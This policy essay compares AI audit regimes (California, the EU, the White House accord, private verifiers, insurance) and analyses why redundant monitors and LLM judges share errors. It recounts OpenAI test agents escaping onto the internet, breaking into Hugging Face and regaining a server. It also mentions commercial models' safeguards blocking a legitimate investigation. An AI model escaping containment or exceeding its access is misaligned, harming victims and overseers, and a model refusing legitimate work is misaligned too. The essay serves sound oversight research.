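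From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to join a state register before they sell or conduct audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not assess a system that it helped to design or operate, so an integrator could not audit its own work. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years. The public can report misconduct to the state, and auditors may not punish employees who do so.

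Under the final law, an individual may not seek or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit, but may do so as soon as their work on it ends. An earlier draft was stricter and barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets licensed accountants follow their profession's own independence rules instead.

AB 1405 requires the audit report to describe what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in its access or evidence, which would improve almost any audit. A reader could tell, for example, that the auditor had never seen one team's logs. But under the law, the report goes only to the company, which already knows what it withheld. The agency can obtain information when it investigates a complaint about the auditor, so in practice it may not be able to read the section on gaps until someone complains.

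### An accord without a public report

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. It creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to control its models, have an internal team check those controls, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on a further check. An independent committee of its board receives the reports and makes sure any problems are fixed, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

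The accord gives directors direct access to the auditor, which is useful if managers have been hiding bad news from them, but the passages quoted do not provide for regulators or the public to receive the report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also does not set a common testing method or provide for the government to appoint an auditor. A company could satisfy the wording by hiring the same contractor every year for a short review of whatever the company chose to show it.

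The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The meetings could spread good practice, but if all six companies adopted the same flawed test, every board would receive the same false assurance.

The federal government may have its own way to examine models. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected on 9 September that the process was confidential, and asked Trump to publish the framework. If officials test the models themselves, they don't have to rely only on a company's auditor. But citizens who can't read the framework or the results still depend on what companies and the White House decide to announce.

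### The European powers to inspect

The EU gives its authorities more power to check AI systems themselves. Under the AI Act, a "notified body" is an organisation, often private, that a national authority has approved to assess products before they go on sale. Few high-risk AI systems need assessment by a notified body. Those that do are mainly some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants assesses the software itself.

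Where the law does require a notified body, the company can usually choose which one. If only one body had the necessary skill, it could lawfully assess every system of that type. But national market supervisors can demand a company's documents and data, and in some circumstances its source code. They can use these to check a notified body's conclusion, even if many will lack the staff to do so often.

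For general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, the AI Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it, NPR reports. Under Article 92, however, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can do so when the information a developer has provided is not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law, or to investigate a serious risk. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than a penalty in Illinois.

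The Digital Services Act has the most detailed rules for auditors in the table, though it doesn't regulate AI models as such. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines, which may use AI to recommend or remove content, to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. An audit firm may not do related non-audit work for the platform in the year before or after the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.

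The platforms still choose and pay their auditors, as the plants did in Gujarat, where a three-year limit failed to prevent false reports. A ten-year limit is therefore unlikely to achieve much alone. The Commission provides better protection because it receives the full report, even when the platform publishes a shorter one, and can inspect the platform or demand data from it. A false report is risky for an auditor if the Commission might check it against its own evidence.

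Illinois could copy this part of the European system without creating a new inspectorate. The state already requires the developer to keep the full report, and the legislature could also require the developer to show it to a few state officials in confidence. The act's existing exemption from freedom of information requests would protect the report.

### The case for private regulators

SB 813 is a much reduced version of "regulatory markets", which Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023. Under their proposal, a government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a certain kind of harm. It would then license private regulators to work out how to achieve them, and each AI developer would have to buy oversight from one.

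The argument for private regulators is that legislators and officials know less about AI models than the companies that build them, and that a detailed rule may be obsolete before it takes effect. Private regulators could hire specialists and revise their methods quickly. If they competed for clients, they would also have a reason to find cheaper and better ways of testing. The government would still decide how much risk to accept, and could withdraw the licence of a private regulator whose clients failed to meet the standard.

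Fathom, a nonprofit, turned a related proposal into model legislation, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom's version is voluntary, and a developer that joins and obtains a certificate gets some protection from lawsuits. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* points out another difference, which is that the private regulator in Hadfield and Clark's version can impose real penalties on a developer, while the one in Fathom's can only refuse or withdraw the certificate and so lose the client's fees.

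That difference matters because a regulator needs a response to small failures. If an IVO finds that a developer has skipped one of 30 required tests, a modest fine would be proportionate. Withdrawing the certificate would be drastic and would cost the IVO perhaps $1 million a year, so an IVO with no milder option will be tempted to accept a promise to do better.

Several governments are trying versions of the idea. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the legal research organisation Institute for Law & AI, describes three of them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. Virginia has asked a state commission to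 study the model. The essay also says that SB 813 failed. The bill's legal protection for certified developers did fail, but the governor signed the bill itself on 9 September.

Of these, the FRONTIER Act would inform a government the most, because the IVO would report to officials as well as to its client. If each developer hired one IVO and officials did no tests of their own, they would still have only one outside source of information about each developer.

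### The comparison with credit rating agencies

Scholl thinks IVOs would repeat the mistakes of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate how safe each bundle was. If an agency hesitated to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government approval, much as IVOs would. But a strict agency lost business immediately, while an agency that gave an inaccurate rating faced consequences only years later, and these were never large enough to threaten its survival.

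The comparison is fair where the developer selects the IVO, and the evidence from Gujarat supports it. It is also a strong objection to the hope that IVOs would compete on rigor, since the developer is the customer and may prefer speed. Scholl adds that some buyers of AI would see a lenient IVO as a sign of a more useful product, because they would not suffer all the harm from a disaster.

The possibility of losing a licence is an answer to this, but it becomes less convincing as the number of IVOs falls, because an IVO that knows the government can't replace it has little to fear. If five IVOs have equal shares of the market and the government removes one, a fifth of the certified developers need a new one. If there are only two, half of the developers do, and the remaining IVO becomes the only auditor for all of them. Scholl reports that governments have deliberately avoided destroying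 large accounting firms because so few were left. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, were fined just $745,000.

Scholl is less persuasive when he argues that random assignment would stop auditors from going easy on clients but would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve their methods. Auditors could still compete on accuracy if a regulator assigned developers at random but gave more of them to IVOs whose earlier findings were confirmed by a back-check, or paid those IVOs more, as the Gujarat experiment did for accurate auditors.

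He also criticises the claim by Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, that IVOs could "insulate the facts" from politics. He replies that vaccines are safe, and this has not kept them out of politics. He is right that certification won't end political arguments about AI. But an official who disagrees with an IVO's conclusion can at least read how the IVO reached it if the law gives her the report, which California's law does not.

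### Would compulsory insurance do better?

LawAI accepts that governments may need private help but objects that the developer would normally select and pay the independent verification organization (IVO). It proposes legally requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that insurers would risk their own money on their assessments.

For example, suppose a careless developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. An insurer that covers the whole amount should expect to pay an average of $10 million a year, so it has good reason to charge more than that or insist on improvements. An IVO that would lose a $20 million licence after the disaster has an expected loss of only $200,000 a year, so it gains by certifying the developer for a $1 million audit fee.

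But the insurer has to know that the chance is 1 percent. Insurers usually estimate such figures from past claims, and catastrophes have produced few relevant ones. Suppose six developers have each operated for four years without a billion-dollar loss. If the yearly risk were constant and the same for each, those 24 company-years would rule out only a risk above about 12 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Based on that record alone, the annual premium for $1 billion of cover could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly $120 million. The record would also be a poor guide to next year's models, which may be able to do things that this year's can't.

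Insurance against ordinary failures is easier to price. If 1,000 companies use AI claims assistants and 50 face a lawsuit in a year, an insurer can start to compare integrators, charge the worse ones more and ask what the better ones do differently. It will also learn about faults that nobody reported to the developer. If the law required insurers to share their claims records, compulsory insurance could give a regulator useful data on this kind of harm within a few years.

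AI poses another difficulty for insurers, which rely on most customers not claiming at the same time. One fault in a popular model could affect thousands of deployers in the same week. An insurer that had sold policies to many of them would face the same kind of common-cause failure as the developers that shared Irregular's test environment, and might be unable to pay.

The policy limit also caps how much the insurer gains from preventing a disaster. If a disaster would cause $50 billion in damage and the policy covers $1 billion, halving a 1 percent annual risk saves the public an average of $250 million a year but saves the insurer only $5 million. The insurer would refuse to spend $10 million on a test that halved the risk, even though the test would be worth it to the public. A higher compulsory limit would help, but fewer insurers could then afford to offer the cover.

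Scholl's point about delayed consequences also applies to insurers. A manager who underprices cover can collect premiums and bonuses for several years before the first large claim. Capital requirements reduce this danger, but regulators would have to set them using the same limited evidence.

An insurer that lacks past data would need experts to inspect the developer, and it would probably hire them from the same small group of evaluators. Insurance would therefore change who chooses and pays the evaluator, but it wouldn't create any new evaluators. LawAI rightly regards how evaluators are chosen and paid as the main flaw in the IVO schemes. If one insurer covered most of the industry, or several insurers accepted the same evaluator's report, everything a regulator knew about a developer's risks could again come from one organisation.

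## When several monitors detect more than one

A law requiring every AI developer to hire two or three auditors instead of one might achieve very little. A second auditor who overlooks the same faults as the first adds no protection against them, and three auditors can be worse than one if the developer needs approval from only one of them. The arithmetic below shows how large these effects are when monitors report honestly, which the models of collusion do not assume.

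### How shared misses limit a second monitor

Suppose a monitor misses a serious fault 30 percent of the time, so m = 0.3. If an equally good second monitor works independently, both miss the fault 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09).

But two monitors often fail for the same reason, such as a log that the developer never kept. If β is the share of each monitor's misses that have a common cause, the chance that both miss the fault is roughly

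βm + ((1 − β)m)².

With β at one half, the chance that both monitors miss the fault is 0.15 + 0.0225, or about 17 percent. The 0.15 is the chance of a shared miss, and the 0.0225 is the chance that the two monitors miss the fault for separate reasons. A third monitor with the same weakness lowers the total only to 15.3 percent, and adding more such monitors cannot lower it below 15 percent.

Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a presentation from a NASA research centre, describes this as a general limit on backup systems. He estimates that common causes account for about a tenth of all failures in typical engineered systems. If the same were true of AI monitors, two would miss 10 percent of faults and three would miss 5 percent, so a third monitor would be worth considering. The four developers that used Irregular did far worse on one fault, the open internet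 connection, for which their β was close to 1.

A second monitor usually still helps when its failures overlap with the first one's. In *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) note that backup parts rarely fail independently but that adding one generally makes a system safer. In the example, the overlapping monitor cuts missed faults from 30 percent to 17 percent.

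However, a much less skilled monitor can do better if it is independent. If the original monitor misses 30 percent of faults and the independent one misses half, the pair would miss 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percent. A hospital might therefore learn more from nurses' imperfect reports of transcription errors than from a second expert firm that reads the same vendor's logs.

### The rule that combines their reports

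Suppose three independent auditors each miss a serious fault 30 percent of the time, and each wrongly objects to 10 percent of sound systems. How often faulty systems are approved and sound ones are blocked depends heavily on whose approval the company needs.

| Approval needed | Faulty systems that get through | Sound systems stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The only auditor | 30% | 10% |
| All three auditors | 2.7% | 27.1% |
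| Any two of the three | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Any one of the three | 65.7% | 0.1% |

If all three auditors must approve, a faulty system gets through only when every auditor misses the fault, which happens with probability 0.3³, or 0.027. If one approval is enough and the company may try all three, the system is blocked only when every auditor catches the fault, so it gets through with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 0.657. The public would be safer under that rule with a single auditor, who would miss the fault with probability 0.3.

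Independence between auditors makes the strict rule safer and the lenient rule more dangerous. If the three auditors always missed the same faults, a company would gain nothing by trying another auditor, and 30 percent of faulty systems would get through under any of these rules. A regulator that recruits auditors with very different methods therefore has to be especially careful not to let companies pick the result they like.

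If one system in ten has a serious fault, then for every 1,000 systems, the strict rule of requiring three approvals instead of one would stop about 27 more faulty systems and about 154 more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if letting a faulty system through does at least six times as much harm as stopping a sound one. It probably does for a model that might help someone build a weapon, but perhaps not for a claims assistant that gives clumsy answers.

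An objection could lead to a closer examination instead of a refusal. The examination would clear many of the sound systems after a delay, but someone other than the company has to run it. If the company can argue with the objecting auditor until she gives in, the strict rule will gradually become the lenient one.

### Shopping for a favourable report

Companies that issue bonds can approach several credit rating agencies and buy only the ratings they like. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models this market. In the model, an agency may understate risk to attract business, and some investors take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues found that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a monopoly, even if they rate bonds as the monopoly would, because issuers can shop around for the most favourable rating.

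A buyer of AI who sees one favourable audit has the same problem as those investors. If we use the error rates above and again assume that one system in ten is faulty, a system that passed its only audit has a 3.6 percent chance of being faulty. If the developer tried up to three auditors and published the first pass, the chance is 6.8 percent, even though the published report could be identical.

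Knowing about the failed audits would help the buyer. A system that one auditor rejected and another approved has about a 21 percent chance of being faulty, twice the chance before anyone examined it. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* analyses the case where outsiders can't tell which agencies an issuer has approached, and so don't know whether an unfavourable rating exists.

Bolton and colleagues recommend requiring issuers to pay an agency before it proposes a rating and to disclose every rating it produces. The two parts work best together because an agency that has already been paid has less reason to inflate its rating, and disclosure stops the issuer from hiding a bad one. An AI law could require developers to register each audit before it begins, so that a missing report would be obvious.

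Some evidence suggests that competition lowers standards in practice. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the credit ratings business, until a third agency, Fitch, became a serious competitor. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Their ratings also tracked the interest rates investors demanded less closely and predicted company defaults less accurately.

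Fitch did not gain customers at random, so something else may have affected both its growth and the older agencies' ratings. But those ratings also became worse at predicting defaults, which is hard to explain as a harmless change in style. This suggests that licensing a third AI auditor could make the existing two more lenient if developers choose among the three.

### Joint audits and compulsory rotation

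In a joint audit, two firms examine the same company and sign one report. If either firm can refuse to sign, the company cannot hide the less favourable opinion. The number of extra faults they find depends on how they divide the work. Suppose each firm misses 30 percent of the faults in the records it reads. If each reads half the records, together they still miss 30 percent. If both read all the records and their misses are independent, they miss 9 percent but do twice the work.

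As a compromise, both firms could read the riskiest records and split the rest. If the riskiest third of the records contains two thirds of the serious faults, the firms would miss about 16 percent of faults, for a third more work than a single audit. This depends on knowing beforehand where the faults are likely to be, which is easier for familiar problems than for new kinds of model behaviour. Each firm also has to reach its own conclusion before it sees the other's, because otherwise one firm's confident mistake could mislead the other.

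Compulsory rotation gives the company a new auditor after a fixed period. An auditor whose method can't detect a certain fault will probably miss it every year, so six annual audits by the same firm may still have a 30 percent chance of missing it. If an independent firm takes over halfway through, the chance that both miss it falls to 9 percent. But the fault may have lasted for three years by then, and the new auditor may do worse than the old one while learning how the company works.

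The evidence on rotating auditors is mixed. Auditors who returned to a factory they had audited before reported fewer violations, but so did inexperienced auditors. In Gujarat, auditors still filed false reports despite a three-year limit on auditing the same plant. Rotation may help least in fields with few evaluators, where it seems most needed, because the new firm is likely to use the same tests as the old one.

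AI developers also replace their models far more often than any law is likely to make them replace their auditors. A ten-year limit like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act could span many generations of models. A fault that lasts until a new auditor arrives is therefore more likely to be in how the developer keeps records and investigates incidents than in a particular model.

### Sagan's warning about nuclear guards

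After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the sites less secure. An extra guard might cause a failure that defeats all the others, guards might work less hard if they expect colleagues to cover for them, and managers who feel safer might take bigger risks.

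In a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, Sagan used jet engines to explain the danger of a shared failure. He assumed that 40 percent of engine failures disable the other engines too, as a fire might. Suppose a plane can fly on any single engine, and each engine fails on 1 percent of flights, far more often than a real one would. With one engine, the plane crashes on 1 percent of flights. A second engine lowers this to 0.8 percent, but a third raises it to 1.2 percent because it adds another possible source of fire.

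Guards can be similarly dangerous because they have access to what they protect. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. An AI monitor that holds a bank's prompts is also a target for thieves. If each monitor has a 2 percent chance per year of leaking the prompts, the chance of at least one leak is 5.9 percent with three monitors and 9.6 percent with five. The two extra monitors would reduce the chance of missing a fault from 2.7 to 0.2 percent at best, so the bank might reasonably stop at three.

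People may also check less carefully when they know that others are checking. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because its builders had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects that a smaller group would have been more likely to notice the mistake, although the crash doesn't prove it.

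Sagan's calculation assumes that a guard working alone is 75 percent effective and that each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004) replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the result depends on the assumed 15-point reduction. He recalculated with each new guard lowering the others' effectiveness by 15 percent, or by 5 percent, of its current level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

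| Number of guards | Each new guard takes off 15 points | Each new guard takes off 15 percent | Each new guard takes off 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The second guard helps under all three assumptions, even Sagan's. His argument therefore supports caution about adding a fourth or fifth monitor much more than it supports refusing a second. Bunn notes that no public data show how strongly real guards rely on one another, and suggests measuring this in exercises with mock attackers.

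Bunn also notes that a larger guard force can require two people to be present for a dangerous task and can more easily survive one traitor. AI developers could use the same two-person rule for deleting logs. But he warns that a site that adds guards in a hurry may overwork them, shorten their training or lower its hiring standards. Because AI auditing has so few specialists, a law that suddenly doubled the number of audits could easily cause the same problems among auditors.

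Sagan's example of overconfidence is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. Four managers at Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, at first supported a delay. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a backup seal. The cold had affected both seals. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributes the decision to launch to NASA's established rules about acceptable risk, which the engineers who wanted a delay lacked the data to satisfy.

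A developer could make the same mistake if it did less of its own testing after hiring a second auditor. If 10 percent of systems are faulty and a single auditor misses 30 percent of faults, 3 percent of all systems are faulty and get through. Two independent auditors who each miss 30 percent reduce this to 0.9 percent. The fault rate would have to rise to 33 percent to cancel that benefit, or to about 17 percent if half of each auditor's misses have a common cause.

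In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a security force and found support for Sagan's concerns about shared failures and reliance on others. Overconfidence left the force more vulnerable to a shared failure, much as Sagan believed had happened with the space shuttle, but it did not reduce security directly. The simulation starts from Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows that they are consistent but not that guards behave this way.

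Other critics questioned the comparison with spare parts. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) thought that redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little relevance to protecting nuclear sites. One reason, according to Ghaffarzadegan, is that a single guard may not be able to do the whole job, so the others are not backups. AI monitors often differ from spare parts in this way too. An insurer that collects customers' complaints and scans its prompts for attacks has two monitors, but neither can replace the other.

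### When the auditors' models make the same mistakes

Two auditors with different owners, clients and staff may still share a cause of error if both use language models to read records, as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation.

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

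The average correlation between two models' errors, ρ, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same cases. A panel of n models then provides about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

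Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as similar between leading models from different companies as between three of Google's Gemini models, so using models from different companies did not help much.

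In the original example, two monitors each miss 30 percent of faults. The chance that both miss a fault is m² + ρm(1 − m), where m is the miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Assuming that half of their misses have a common cause implies a correlation of 0.39, almost exactly what Kohli found, and a 17 percent chance of a double miss. A correlation of 0.56 would raise that chance to 21 percent. Reading an agent's transcripts is a different task from comparing two answers, so the real correlation could be higher or lower, but an auditor has no good reason to assume that it is zero.

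*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a still higher figure for forecasting, an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research rather than the same questions, so the comparison is rough. A surprising event would also mislead most forecasters at once, whether or not they thought alike.

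A model used as a judge may also overrate similar models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67 percent of a more accurate Llama model's. Judges favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy. Two auditors using the same AI tools could therefore overrate the same system.

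A majority vote does little to solve this. On the Colombian questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but nobody could have known which model was right without already knowing the answer.

Disagreement between models is still a useful reason for a person to check a case. But in Kohli's test the nine models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 questions, so people would have had to check more than two thirds of them. The models agreed on the wrong answer to 29 of the remaining 319, and nobody would have checked those 29. Kohli deliberately included many questions that people find ambiguous, so routine records might produce less disagreement. Even so, auditors need to read some cases on which their tools agree, and should choose them at random.

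More varied tools can help. Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones. The small models made different mistakes, so the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 percent achieved by GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a harder set of safety questions, the mixed panel scored 71.3 percent and the three models scored 68 percent. A weaker model may therefore be more useful for flagging possible problems than as an equal vote on whether they are real.

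Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to find out which mistakes judges share. A regulator could do this with auditors by planting 100 known faults in a set of test records. If two auditors each missed 30 faults and their misses were independent, they should have about 9 misses in common, so the second auditor would have caught about 21 faults that the first missed. If they had 20 misses in common, the second would have caught only 10.

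## Ways to add a second channel to an AI deployment

Two auditors who read the same logs will miss many of the same problems, so a second channel is most useful when its evidence comes from a different source. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the first evidence came from the victim.

### Detection by the company under attack

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
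|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site | Apparently nobody at the time |
| By 26 May | Models that OpenAI was testing reached the internet | A team at OpenAI |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, but not whose model was responsible |
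| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Neither company saw the connection |
| 19 July | A security tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its own systems | OpenAI, which still saw no connection |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | Everyone |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's software detected an intrusion in routine security data. The company shut out the AI agents, reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public that an autonomous AI system had carried it out. It did not know which model the system used.

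OpenAI's statement on 21 July that its own security team had discovered the activity gives the company too much credit (OpenAI, 2026). According to OpenAI's technical report in August, the alert on 19 July concerned what agents were doing inside OpenAI's network, which was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. While following up the alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials, and it had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

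Each company had half of the evidence, and they made the connection only by comparing the halves. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* puts their first communication on or around 20 July, so the inquiry on 17 July may have been no more than a routine customer's question. (OpenAI said the Reuters article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.)

Such discoveries could depend less on luck if, whenever a victim announced an attack by an AI system, every developer that runs hacking tests searched its records for contact with that victim. Anthropic did something similar after OpenAI's announcement and found its own incidents within about a day. A search by OpenAI on 17 July would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have caught the agents before 19 July, when some of them used material left over from the earlier attack to regain control of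 an OpenAI server.

Victims need skill and equipment to serve as a channel. Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. A hospital or a small charity could not have done this. Neither of the victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed Claude's intrusion. Victims also can't report harm they don't notice, such as underpayment by a claims assistant.

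### Researchers who don't need the developer's permission

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face on 13 May, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026). OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents stole a user's credential that day, but researchers who reviewed his evidence thought the activity went further. They found no sign that it led to a breach.

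The Nightingale Collective, the research group that Sydney Von Arx founded, traced malicious activity on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after Nightingale found the activity. Outsiders also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki, where probably nobody was left to notice an intruder.

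These researchers worked for neither company, so OpenAI could not choose their records or edit their conclusions. But they can study only what an AI system does in places they can reach. They would have found nothing if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, and they cannot observe an insurer's claims assistant or a classified system.

Some legal protection would let researchers test more deployments. A researcher could test an insurer's claims assistant by posing as a customer and asking it 500 questions about a policy, but the insurer's terms of use might forbid this. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", which protect people from legal action over good-faith safety research if they follow accepted practices. These conditions are needed because an unconditional promise not to sue would also protect someone who copied customers' files and claimed it was research.

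Researchers also need computers and access to models. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) proposes a network of institutes at universities and nonprofits, funded by governments and philanthropists, that would test systems before and after release and publish the results. She notes that groups without a relationship with a developer often can't get full access now. Funding alone would not make these institutes independent if, like today's evaluators, they had to stay on good terms with developers to get access.

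### Two parties with a record of the same events

An integrator that keeps the only log can delete an embarrassing entry without anyone else being able to prove it. Its customer could detect changes by keeping a full second copy, but there is a cheaper way.

A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, a kind of fingerprint. Changing one letter of the text produces a different fingerprint. In a tamper-evident log, the software computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

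fᵢ = H(fᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Each fingerprint in the log depends on its own entry and all earlier ones, so altering entry 500 changes fingerprint 500 and every later one. If the integrator sends a hospital its latest fingerprint every hour, it can't rewrite last week's log without producing fingerprints that don't match those the hospital already holds. At 32 bytes each, a year of hourly fingerprints takes up about 280 kilobytes. Web browsers rely on public logs built on the same principle to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

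The hospital can't read a prompt from its fingerprint, but it could guess a short prompt and check whether the fingerprints match. The integrator can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry and keeping the number secret until an inspection.

Fingerprints reveal changes to a log entry but not requests that the integrator never logged. Finding those requires a count from someone else, such as a cloud provider that already counts requests because it charges for each one. If the provider counts 100,000 requests in a month and the integrator's log contains 99,980, 20 are missing from the log. This works only if the integrator doesn't also run the provider's machines, and both need to use the same rule for counting requests that software sends twice after a network error.

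A developer or regulator may need less detail than the hospital, so the integrator could send it weekly totals of requests, refusals and high-risk prompts. Small totals can still identify people. If only one doctor works on a ward at night and the summary shows one high-risk request from that ward at 3 a.m., readers could work out that she made it. Merging any group of fewer than ten requests into a larger group would usually prevent this.

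However, a summary that the integrator writes from its own log still relies on the integrator to report accurately. Someone has to compare it with the full record occasionally, on dates the integrator can't predict.

### Government testers and their access to models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the British government its own evidence about new models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. But AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill.

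That goodwill proved unreliable. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI test it. AISI's director told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Three weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold them from AISI until American officials had finished their own tests.

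AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost all access. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though the government did not list them all. He said that a country that relies on "someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Britain's access therefore depends on the American government as well as on the developers.

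The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also works through voluntary agreements, which by May 2026 it had with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway doubts its independence because it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and she objects to its focus on national security. Neither point shows that its tests are bad, but CAISI depends on the five companies' willingness to cooperate, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them.

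Money also limits what these bodies can do. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the American agency's budget at $10 million a year, a small fraction of AISI's. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, has more legal power than either because it can demand access, but it needs enough specialists to use that power.

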